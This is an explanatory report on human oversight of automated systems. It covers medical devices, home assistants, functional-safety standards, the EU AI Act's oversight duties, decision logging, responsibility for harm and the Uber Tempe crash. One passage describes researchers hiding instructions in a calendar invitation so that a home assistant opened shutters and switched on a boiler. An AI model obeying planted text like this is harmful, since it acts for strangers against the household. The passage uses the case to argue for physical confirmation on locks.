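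In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. A user who believes such a reading may eat sugar or skip a dose of insulin. If the sensor also controls a pump, the pump delivers less insulin. Both errors raise blood sugar, so their effects add up. A finger-prick test can expose the fault because it does not depend on the sensor, but the user needs a reason to do one.

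### When the user departs from the design

Ngabonziza and colleagues built an image-based detector for unannounced meals. It was right in only 60 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the patient, on test data where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. A second type of image classifier scored between 45 and 63 per cent.

The average accuracy was about 64 per cent. If the detector is equally accurate for meals and for ordinary periods, and one period in ten contains an unannounced meal, then in 100 periods it would catch about six of the ten meals and raise about 32 false alerts. Only one alert in six would be right. A pump should not deliver insulin on such weak evidence, since a dose for an uneaten meal could be dangerous. The software could ask the user whether she has eaten, but she would probably stop answering if it asked several times a day when she hadn't.

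*Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a case in which the user follows every instruction. She announces a meal, takes the recommended insulin and then exercises hard. Exercise makes her body more sensitive to insulin, so the dose that was correct becomes too large and her glucose can fall dangerously low. Testing every possible sequence of meals and exercise would take too much computing, so the paper proposes learning the probabilities of each user's habits, such as how often a walk follows lunch, and simulating the most likely sequences first. This makes sensible use of limited testing time, but unusual days get the least testing, and the user may also be least prepared for them.

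### Thermostats and language-model assistants at home

A learning thermostat works out a heating schedule from when people turn it up or down, often also using sensors that detect whether anyone is home. An assistant built on a language model can turn an ordinary sentence into commands for many devices. Designs vary, but the two kinds of system typically differ greatly.

| | Learning thermostat | Language-model assistant |
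|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Heating or cooling | Any device the owner connects, such as locks, heating or an oven |
| What it acts on | Temperature, presence and past adjustments | Requests, and sometimes messages or calendar entries |
| Who can override it | Anyone who can reach the dial | The account holder, and others if the device has its own switch or key |
| If the connection fails | The schedule continues, but phone control stops | A cloud-based assistant stops, and devices may stay as they are |

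A thermostat is easier to supervise because it does one thing slowly and people in the room can feel the result. It can still do harm if nobody is home or the residents are frail. In January 2016, a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left homes without heating. A backup mechanical thermostat that switches the heating on near freezing point would protect the pipes.

When a language-model assistant controls devices in a home, the owner may not know which text led to a command. In 2025, the security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When a user asked Google's Gemini assistant about her calendar, it also read the hidden text, which allowed the researchers to open shutters and switch on a boiler in a home. Google has since added safeguards. The demonstration does not show how often criminals use this method, but it illustrates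 why an assistant that reads messages from strangers should not be able to unlock a door by itself.

Designers can sort a home assistant's commands the same way as the waterworks' actions. Switching on a lamp needs no approval. Unlocking a door should require confirmation through something the assistant cannot operate, such as a code entered on the lock. The lock also needs a key or handle that works without power, so that people can leave during a fire. An oven needs its own timer and temperature limit, because an assistant that loses its connection cannot switch the oven off.

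Other residents may not have agreed to any of this. A thermostat learns mostly from whoever adjusts it, so a tenant or child who never touches the dial may live with somebody else's schedule. The person who holds a lock's account can shut others out from anywhere. In 2018 the New York Times reported that abusive partners were using connected thermostats, locks and lights to harass people at home. Physical controls help because they work for everyone in the home, but residents also need a way to find out who holds an account and have that access removed.

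### Time, harm and what the user can see

These systems differ most in how long the supervisor has and whether she can recognise a fault.

| System | Time to respond | Worst harm | Can it be reversed? | Can the supervisor tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Seconds | Deaths in and outside the car | No | Only by watching the road |
| Driverless taxi waiting for an answer | As long as it can safely stand still | Deaths outside the car | Until the car moves | Only from what the car sends |
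| Insulin pump | Minutes to hours | Death of the user | Partly, with sugar or more insulin | By a finger-prick test, if she is awake and alert |
| Thermostat | Usually hours | Illness from cold, burst pipes | The temperature, but not the damage | Yes, if someone is at home |
| Assistant with a lock or oven | Seconds to hours | Burglary, fire | The command, but not the damage | Often not, if everyone is out |

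A Level 2 car needs emergency braking and speed limits more than another warning, because its driver has only seconds to react. An insulin pump often leaves time for a person to help, and cheap finger-prick tests and alarms that reach a second person make that help more likely. Insulin users also have a stronger reason than most customers to learn how their system works, because they bear most of the harm themselves, while a Level 2 driver can harm strangers. In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and all three people who died were in other cars.

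## What safety standards and laws require

A plant's engineers can work out for themselves which limits, alarms and tests would prevent harm. Standards give them a common method for deciding how dependable each protection must be, and some laws set out who must be able to supervise an AI system. Few of these texts are binding yet, because most standards are voluntary until a law, permit or contract refers to them, and the European Union's main duties on human oversight of AI don't start until December 2027.

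### Setting a safety integrity level

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under both, engineers begin with the hazard:

1. They identify what could go wrong and estimate how often it would happen without the protection.
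2. They decide how often it may happen.
3. They allow for other, independent protections.
4. The gap that remains is the risk reduction the new protection must provide, and it determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

If a protection acts less than about once a year, its safety integrity level is based on the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the level is based on how often it fails dangerously.

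| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Hours per dangerous failure, if it acts often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 100,000 to 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 million to 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10 million to 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 100 million to 1 billion |

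Take the waterworks' separate shut-off, which has its own chlorine sensor and closes a valve on the chlorine line. Suppose that a fault the dose cap cannot stop, such as a pump jammed at full speed, happens once in ten years. An operator who gets an alarm and diverts the tank fails one time in ten, the figure HSE considers typical. The company decides that overdosed water may reach customers once in 5,000 years. The shut-off's probability of failure can then be at most

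*0.0002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.02,*

which is SIL 1. If the company gave the operator no credit, the figure would be 0.002, or SIL 2. Counting on a person therefore lowers the requirement by one level, but only if she has time to act and her alarm doesn't depend on the shut-off's sensor.

Engineers then check whether the equipment is good enough. For a simple device that technicians test at regular intervals,

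*average probability of failure ≈ rate of hidden failures × test interval ÷ 2.*

If the shut-off suffers 0.03 hidden failures a year, the result is 0.015 when technicians test it annually, which meets the target, but 0.03 when they test it every two years, which doesn't. A missed test can therefore put the shut-off outside the target even if the equipment hasn't changed.

### Why learned models fit the method poorly

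The formula describes parts that break at random, but software fails whenever it receives an input that its design handles wrongly. IEC 61508 therefore controls how software is developed. Developers must specify what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code, review and test the result, and assess the effect of every change.

A learned model is hard to develop this way because reviewers have no written rule to trace and each retraining changes the whole model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

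Testing cannot easily fill the gap. To meet SIL 1, the lowest level, a safety function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The four years without model-related problems at the ENEOS chemical plant amount to about 35,000 hours. Testing several identical machines at once could provide the evidence faster, but only if they all encountered the conditions that matter.

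ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Waterworks example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety function | A learned model decides when to close the chlorine valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A learned diagnostic tells technicians that the shut-off's sensor is wearing out |
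| B1, B2 | Helps people develop the safety system | A coding assistant drafts the shut-off's logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The dosing model |
| D | Is outside it, and separation prevents any effect | A forecast of next month's chlorine purchases |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, which are available. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might be Class I, whereas a large neural network would be Class II at best.

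The dosing model is at usage level C, so it is not a safety function, but the shut-off must respond to every dangerous error it makes. If such errors rose from one in ten years to one a year, the shut-off's permitted probability of failure would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and it would need SIL 2. IEC 61511 forbids engineers to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than about once in 11 years. That limit is a sensible starting point for a learned control system, but a plant that measures a worse rate should use the measured rate.

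TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts, but it was still a draft in 2025. ISO/IEC 42105, which is meant to give guidance on human oversight of AI systems, was also still a draft that year. Until engineers have an agreed method for Class II and III technology, the safest course is to let a learned model control the process but keep the safety function conventional.

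### Robots and vehicles

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. It covers both the robot and the workplace around it, since an arm that is safe on its own can still crush someone against a wall. When a person programs a robot from inside its fence, the standard allows the robot to move at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the person holds a switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand, as they might in a panic.

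For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. The Ford whose cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed, for example, worked as its engineers intended. ISO 21448 directs engineers to look for situations that the sensors or software cannot handle, including foreseeable misuse such as inattention by the driver, and to try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this to AI in vehicles, with provisions on training data, the safety argument and monitoring after sale.

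These vehicle standards suit learned models better than a failure rate does, because a model's mistakes are usually of this kind. However, nobody can count the dangerous situations that remain undiscovered.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners have published guidance on AI in operational technology for companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies advise limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

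The agencies write "limit" rather than "forbid", which leaves room for the waterworks to dose automatically even if a human in the loop means prior approval. A strict approval requirement would rule out automatic dosing, since nobody can usefully approve 1,440 decisions a day. Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to create a point where a person can intervene. A rule that holds the waterworks' dose at 2.5 mg/L until the operator approves more creates such a point.

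The guidance also covers what a company needs before anything goes wrong:

- A list of every AI component and of everything that relies on it.
- Logs of inputs and outputs, in which the AI has an identity distinct from any human user or ordinary machine.
- Known limits of safe behaviour, and a threshold for returning to control without AI.
- Staff who can check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.
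- A contract that lets the operator switch AI features off and obliges the vendor to report signs that the AI can give improper advice.

The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which rules out blaming the software but does not specify whether the responsible human is the operator, her manager or the vendor's engineer. The guidance leaves companies to assign these roles in advance.

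The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are broadly written for office-style information technology. The three standards they list, all from the European standards body ETSI, concern cyber security, so they will not help an operator decide whether a chlorine sensor is stuck. The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. All of the guidance is voluntary.

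### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human oversight duties cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act generally does not count a system as AI if it only follows rules written entirely by people, such as "raise the dose if the residual is below 0.5 mg/L". These duties would therefore probably not have covered the 737 MAX's MCAS, even though it needed supervision as much as any learned model does.

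An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself. In either case, the product must also require a third-party assessment. The rule applies whether or not the manufacturer sells the AI separately.

Critical infrastructure is the other route that matters for plants. The European Commission lists safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this route as narrow under the Commission's draft guidelines, because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

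The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

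The waterworks' dosing model probably qualifies, because the chlorine is added to protect health and a wrong dose can make people ill. However, the European Union's *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people who depend on it, but that are not needed for it to function. A waterworks can hardly function without dosing, so on that reading the dosing model would not be high-risk, while a learned detector of false chlorine readings would be. This would be an odd result, since the dosing model can do more harm. A recital guides interpretation but cannot override an article, so the waterworks should plan on the dosing model being high-risk.

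### Dates and exemptions

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which is sixteen months and one year later than planned, respectively. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

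If a type of system is already on the market when the duties start, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A private waterworks that installed its dosing model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting them. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

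Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk class. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which used to require them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding and no longer requires any particular level.

### Article 14: what the supplier must make possible

The Act divides oversight between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and these measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

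| What overseers must be able to do | At the waterworks | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the model cannot tell a stuck sensor from dirtier water | How quickly they must notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that "chlorine is low" may be false | Whether awareness changes what they do |
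| Interpret the output correctly | See why the dose rose | How much explanation is enough |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Disconnect the model and dose by hand | What to do when nobody can reverse the effect |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press a button that leaves the pump at a fixed dose | What the safe state is |

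All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so automatic dosing is allowed. It also has no equivalent of the time condition. A working stop button that no one can reach before the harm occurs might appear to satisfy the last row, but it should still fail the general requirement of effective oversight, which is why that requirement matters more than the list.

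*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that the waterworks has a stop button, but would need something like the 60 simulated sessions to find out whether operators press it in time, and the Act does not set a pass mark for the results.

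Another weakness of the duty on automation bias is that the Act concentrates on providers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard an awareness requirement is to enforce. The criticism is persuasive because, although a provider can put a warning on the screen, the waterworks decides how many plants one operator watches and whether it blames her for a needless stop. Given the experiments on automation bias, a warning alone is unlikely to achieve much.

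### Article 26: what the plant must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's side.

| Duty | At the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Calibrate sensors and set limits as the supplier specifies |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | An operator who can test the water, may divert the tank without asking, and has time to do both |
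| Make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Use sensors suited to the plant's water |
| Monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use | Switch to fixed or manual dosing |
| Report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first | Report an overdose that harms customers |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Store the model's readings and commands |
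| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Inform the operators before the model affects their jobs |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Provide information that inspectors need |

The second duty helps the supervisor most. A deployer whose operators were unsure whether they could stop the AI, as some were at the ENEOS plant, would struggle to show that those operators had the necessary authority. However, deployers remain free to organise their staff, and the Act does not limit how many plants one operator may supervise or require a minimum amount of practice.

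Neither the Act's duty on input data nor Article 15, its rule on robustness, explicitly requires the plant to check that each reading is true. For example, a stuck sensor may report a chlorine level of 0.2 mg/L that is relevant to dosing and typical of many past days, but false. Article 15 partly covers this case by requiring providers to make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups.

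Because of the duty to suspend, the waterworks legally needs a working fallback. Without one, it would have to either break the law or supply unsafe water.

Article 26 also does not cover everyone who supervises a machine. A learned controller in an insulin pump would probably be high-risk, because the pump is a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. But somebody who uses AI privately is not a deployer, so at home nobody has a legal duty to assign a competent overseer. The pump's safety then depends on what the manufacturer builds in. The Commission may also relax some of the manufacturer's duties, including those in Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal protection. It must specify any such cases by 2 August 2027.

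### How the Omnibus treats machinery

Before the Omnibus, a manufacturer of AI-enabled machinery had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products for which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Cars and aircraft were already on that list. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act therefore do not directly govern AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine.

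The Commission must instead add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so a factory could buy a robot that its manufacturer had designed for effective oversight without any duty under these two laws to have someone with the necessary training and authority oversee it. General workplace-safety law may cover part of this gap, but it was not written for that purpose.

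The gap may be smaller for infrastructure. The exemption mentions only AI that is high-risk through a product, so a learned safety component in a water supply should remain under Articles 14 and 26 even if it controls a machine.

The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply from 20 January 2027. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need a third-party assessment. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that stops learning before it is sold. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and space, must record data on safety-related decisions, and must allow people to correct them at all times.

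The Regulation is more specific about supervision for mobile machines that drive themselves, such as autonomous loaders. The supervisor must receive a full and accurate overview of what the machine is doing, along with alerts about present or impending danger. She may restart or move it remotely only if she can see the area where it works, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active, which is a stronger requirement than any in Article 14.

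### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's failings by adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, when the combination has problems of its own, such as automation bias and handovers that come too late.

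Some legal scholars recommend that lawmakers regulate the human and the machine as one system and specify the person's role in it. Someone who corrects errors needs different tools from someone who takes over in an emergency or is accountable afterwards. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where this approach has succeeded.

US rules and guidance on human oversight differ by field. Federal law limits train crews to 12 hours on duty at a stretch and requires engineers to be certified. On many main lines, an automatic system stops the train if the engineer does not brake in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each control-room operator, sets a minimum crew size, and requires an operating test every year. For medical devices whose misuse could cause serious harm, the Food and Drug Administration recommends tests in which at least 15 people from each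 group of users operate the device in realistic conditions.

These rules cover fatigue, staffing, regular practice and other matters that Articles 14 and 26 leave to the provider or the plant. However, a test with 15 users can expose a confusing display but cannot establish that failures are rare. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The nuclear rules would be too expensive for most plants, although a small waterworks could copy the yearly operating test at little cost.

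Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Act addresses part of their criticism by adding a duty to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. That duty is in Article 26, which is missing from the list for machinery, so the weakness could return for factories.

### Who must do what

| Who | What they do | Text | Does it bind? |
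|---|---|---|---|
| Plant owners and safety engineers | Find hazards, set safety integrity levels, test protections | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Only through a law, permit or contract |
| Engineers who use AI in or near safety functions | Classify the use and the technology | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No |
| Robot makers and installers | Limit speed, force and access | ISO 10218 | Only through a law or contract |
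| Vehicle makers | Look for hazards that arise without a fault, and manage AI-specific risks | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Only through a law or contract |
| Critical infrastructure operators | Limit AI control without a person, log inputs and outputs, keep a fallback | Joint guidance of December 2025 | No |
| Organisations that supply or use AI | Support their staff's understanding of it | AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, already |
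| Providers of high-risk AI | Make effective oversight possible | AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| Deployers of high-risk AI | Appoint competent overseers, monitor, suspend, report | AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from the same dates |
| Machinery makers | Keep self-evolving machines within limits and correctable | Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
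| European Commission | Add AI requirements for machinery | Digital Omnibus | Yes, to apply by 2 August 2028 |

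## Records of decisions and responsibility for harm

After an automated system hurts someone, investigators have to reconstruct what it did, and a court may have to decide who pays. Both tasks depend on records that engineers chose to keep before anything went wrong.

### What to record

A log of only the waterworks' chlorine doses would be of little use after an overdose, because the first increases look the same whether the sensor is stuck or the water has become dirtier. An investigator has to trace each dose to the reading that prompted it.

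| Record | Example from the day of the stuck sensor | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 0.2 mg/L, from the chlorine sensor after mixing | What the software received |
| Time of measurement | 02:00:00, accurate to one second | Which decision used the reading |
| Calibration | Six days earlier, passed | Whether the sensor was already inaccurate |
| Transformations | Averaged over ten seconds, converted to mg/L | Whether software altered the value |
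| Model version and output | Version 12, "dose too low" | Which model made the estimate |
| Decision rule | Add 0.1 mg/L if the dose is too low | Why the estimate led to this dose |
| Command | Set the pump to 1.6 mg/L | What the controller ordered |
| Physical result | Pump delivered 1.6 kg an hour; hand test found 0.6 mg/L | Whether the pump obeyed, and what happened to the water |

The physical result must be measured with an instrument the model does not use, because the stuck sensor's next reading is not evidence of the true residual.

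Clock errors matter because the loop makes a decision every minute. If the sensor's clock ran 90 seconds fast, its readings would be timestamped after the doses they caused, and an investigator could match them to the wrong decisions.

In *IoXT* (Internet of Explainable Things), Georgiades (2026) proposes that connected devices keep linked records of this kind by design. Existing methods can explain why a model produced an output, but not which sensor supplied the data or whether the actuator carried out the command. Engineers cannot reliably add these links after an accident if the system never recorded them.

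The proposal requires records that can be traced in both directions. Trace-back starts from an action and leads to the decision and readings behind it. Trace-forward starts from a suspect sensor or message and finds every action it may have influenced. If technicians discovered that the waterworks' sensor had been drifting for 30 days, trace-forward would give them 43,200 dosing decisions to review. After a serious event, the system should also freeze the records from that period so that nobody can rewrite them.

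### How complete a trace is

Georgiades measures completeness as

*completeness = verified links ÷ required links.*

Suppose the waterworks requires six links for each dose, connecting the sensor reading, the processed value, the model's output, the decision, the command, the pump's action and the measured result in that order. After an overdose, investigators find that the software kept no raw readings, so they cannot connect the processed value to the sensor. Engineers have also replaced the model without recording which version was running that night, so the investigators cannot verify the link between the processed value and the model's output. Four of the six links remain, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

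Under a rule that Georgiades calls "No Orphan Actuation", every consequential action must be traceable to the decision that authorised it and to the source evidence. If an action cannot be traced to both, the system must mark the trace as incomplete.

The ratio weights every link equally. The waterworks would also score 0.67 if it had lost the last two links instead, but then investigators would know why the dose rose without knowing what the pump did. A list of the missing links is more useful to them than the ratio.

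Small gaps in recording add up. If each of the six links is intact 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 94 per cent of doses have a complete trace. With 1,440 decisions a day, about 84 would lack one.

In an early preprint, Georgiades defines the measures but does not test them on a working system, and the proposed certification does not exist yet. The rule suits the waterworks because its readings take up little space. A car with many cameras would have to store summaries of some data, which the proposal allows.

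Even a complete trace does not prove cause, as Georgiades acknowledges. If customers fell ill on the day the sensor stuck, the trace would connect the false reading to the overdose, but a contaminant that chlorine does not remove could have caused the illness. Engineers could test the link between the reading and the overdose by rerunning the stored model with the true residual of 0.5 mg/L. If the model then did not raise the dose, the false reading caused the overdose. Engineers can run this test only if they kept the exact model version and its inputs.

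### Who could answer for an overdose

At least five parties could have contributed to the waterworks' overdose.

| Party | Possible failing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | Sold a sensor that sticks without reporting a fault | Failure reports from other customers |
| Model developer | Never tested the model with stuck readings | Test results for the installed version |
| Integrator, who assembled the system | Left out the dose cap or the comparison with a prediction | Design documents and list of hazards |
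| Operating company | Skipped calibration, or gave one operator too many plants | Maintenance and staffing records |
| Supervisor | Ignored an alarm that she had time to act on | Alarm log and the times of her actions |

Several of these failings could be real at once. The trace from sensor to pump covers mainly the night of the accident, so it would contain little about a test that the developer omitted two years earlier. An inquiry that relies on the trace alone will tend to find the supervisor's mistake first, because the trace records her actions.

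### Blame that fits nobody, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it would do. A machine that changes its behaviour as it learns may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine itself cannot sensibly be blamed either.

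Whoever chooses to use an unpredictable machine takes a risk, and critics can reply that they could have limited it, tested it for longer or kept it out of the job. But taking a risk does not always deserve blame. If a company took every reasonable precaution and an unforeseeable harm still followed, it might be blameless and still owe the victim money, because the law can make a company pay when nobody was careless. The gap is therefore more serious for blame than for compensation. A retrained model that began to misjudge one rare kind of water might leave such a gap, but the stuck sensor does not, because engineers know that sensors stick.

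Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator with limited control is wrongly blamed for an accident, which protects the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

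The phrase "moral crumple zone" could excuse too much, because some supervisors really do ignore alarms or neglect their work. But Elish's argument compares how much blame an operator receives with how much control she had, so it can still apply to an operator who is at fault if her employer's decisions did more to cause the accident.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Georgiades's trace, by contrast, leads to data and decisions but not necessarily to a responsible person.

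When the sensor is stuck, automatic dosing fails the tracking condition, because the staff want safe water but the system raises the dose when the water is already fine. It would also fail the tracing condition if the engineer who understood the model had left and nobody had replaced her.

Both conditions are vague. People disagree about which reasons are relevant, and a company could name a "responsible" engineer who has no real influence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) responded by turning the conditions into properties that designers can work towards, such as matching a person's responsibility to her ability and authority to control the system. An auditor can examine this by asking, for instance, whether the waterworks operator may divert the tank without permission, but somebody still has to judge how much control is enough.

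### Explanation against attribution

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that arrangements that make a system easier to explain also make responsibility harder to assign. They distinguish arrangements by how much a person can change the result:

- In trivial monitoring, she can only let the machine continue or stop it.
- In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and she makes one choice at the end.
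- In an involved interaction, the machine consults her repeatedly and uses each answer in its next step.

In an involved interaction at the waterworks, the program might prompt the operator to judge first whether the chlorine reading is plausible, then whether a storm has dirtied the water, and finally how cautious the dose should be. Each prompt reveals part of the calculation, but if the dose is wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether an answer or a calculation was decisive. If the operator has only a stop button, the operator's contribution is clear but the model's reasoning is hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

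Their argument is conceptual, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. Engineers who kept the operator's answers could rerun the calculation with one answer changed. This would often identify the decisive step, though not if several answers mattered only in combination. A clear assignment of responsibility can also be unfair. The person holding the stop button is easy to identify as the last one who could have prevented the harm, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Chiodo and colleagues also warn against using the human as a scapegoat.

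One suggestion is that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers who had been exposed to asbestos in several jobs could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Courts would struggle to apply this to a supervisor and a model, because their contributions cannot be divided by anything like years of exposure. Parliament also reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer.

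### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

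| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed that she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed again that she was stationary |
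| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded its first alert and began to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and needed only about 42 metres to stop, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

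Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. Once the delay ended and a collision was unavoidable, the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. In-car video showed her looking towards her phone until about a second before impact. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force.

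Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Fortune adds that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

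The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. In 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator. They are right about criminal liability, but Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. Although the amount is confidential and a settlement is not a finding of liability, the operator did not face all the consequences alone.

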